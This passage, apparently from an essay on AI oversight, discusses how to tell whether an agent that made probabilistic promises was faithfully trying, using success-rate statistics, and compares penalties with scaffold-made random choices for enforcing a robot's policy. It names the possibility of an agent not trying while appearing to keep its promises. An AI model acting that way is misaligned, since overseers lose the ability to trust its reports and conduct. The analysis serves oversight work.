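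Somebody then has to find out what policy the agent followed, and one failure is weak evidence, since an agent that promised 0.54 and acted faithfully will fail 46 per cent of the time. Out of 100 independent promises at 0.54, a faithful agent should keep about 54, give or take 5, so 40 successes would be good evidence that it was not trying, while four successes out of ten would be almost no evidence. Few instances run long enough to build a long record, so a reputation is more useful when it belongs to the deployed system than to a single instance. Even then, the record can mislead if the operator stopped many instances at once.

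A penalty also differs from a promise in the case of the robot that promised to go to the less rewarding place half the time. Suppose that place is worth 1 less to the robot. A penalty above 1 for not going would make it go every time, and a penalty below 1 would never make it go. The robot would be willing to choose at random only if the penalty were exactly 1, and even then it would have no reason to prefer equal chances. The scaffold could instead make the random choice, record it and check that the robot complied. A penalty for disobeying the recorded choice would work, but only because someone had already determined which policy the robot should follow.
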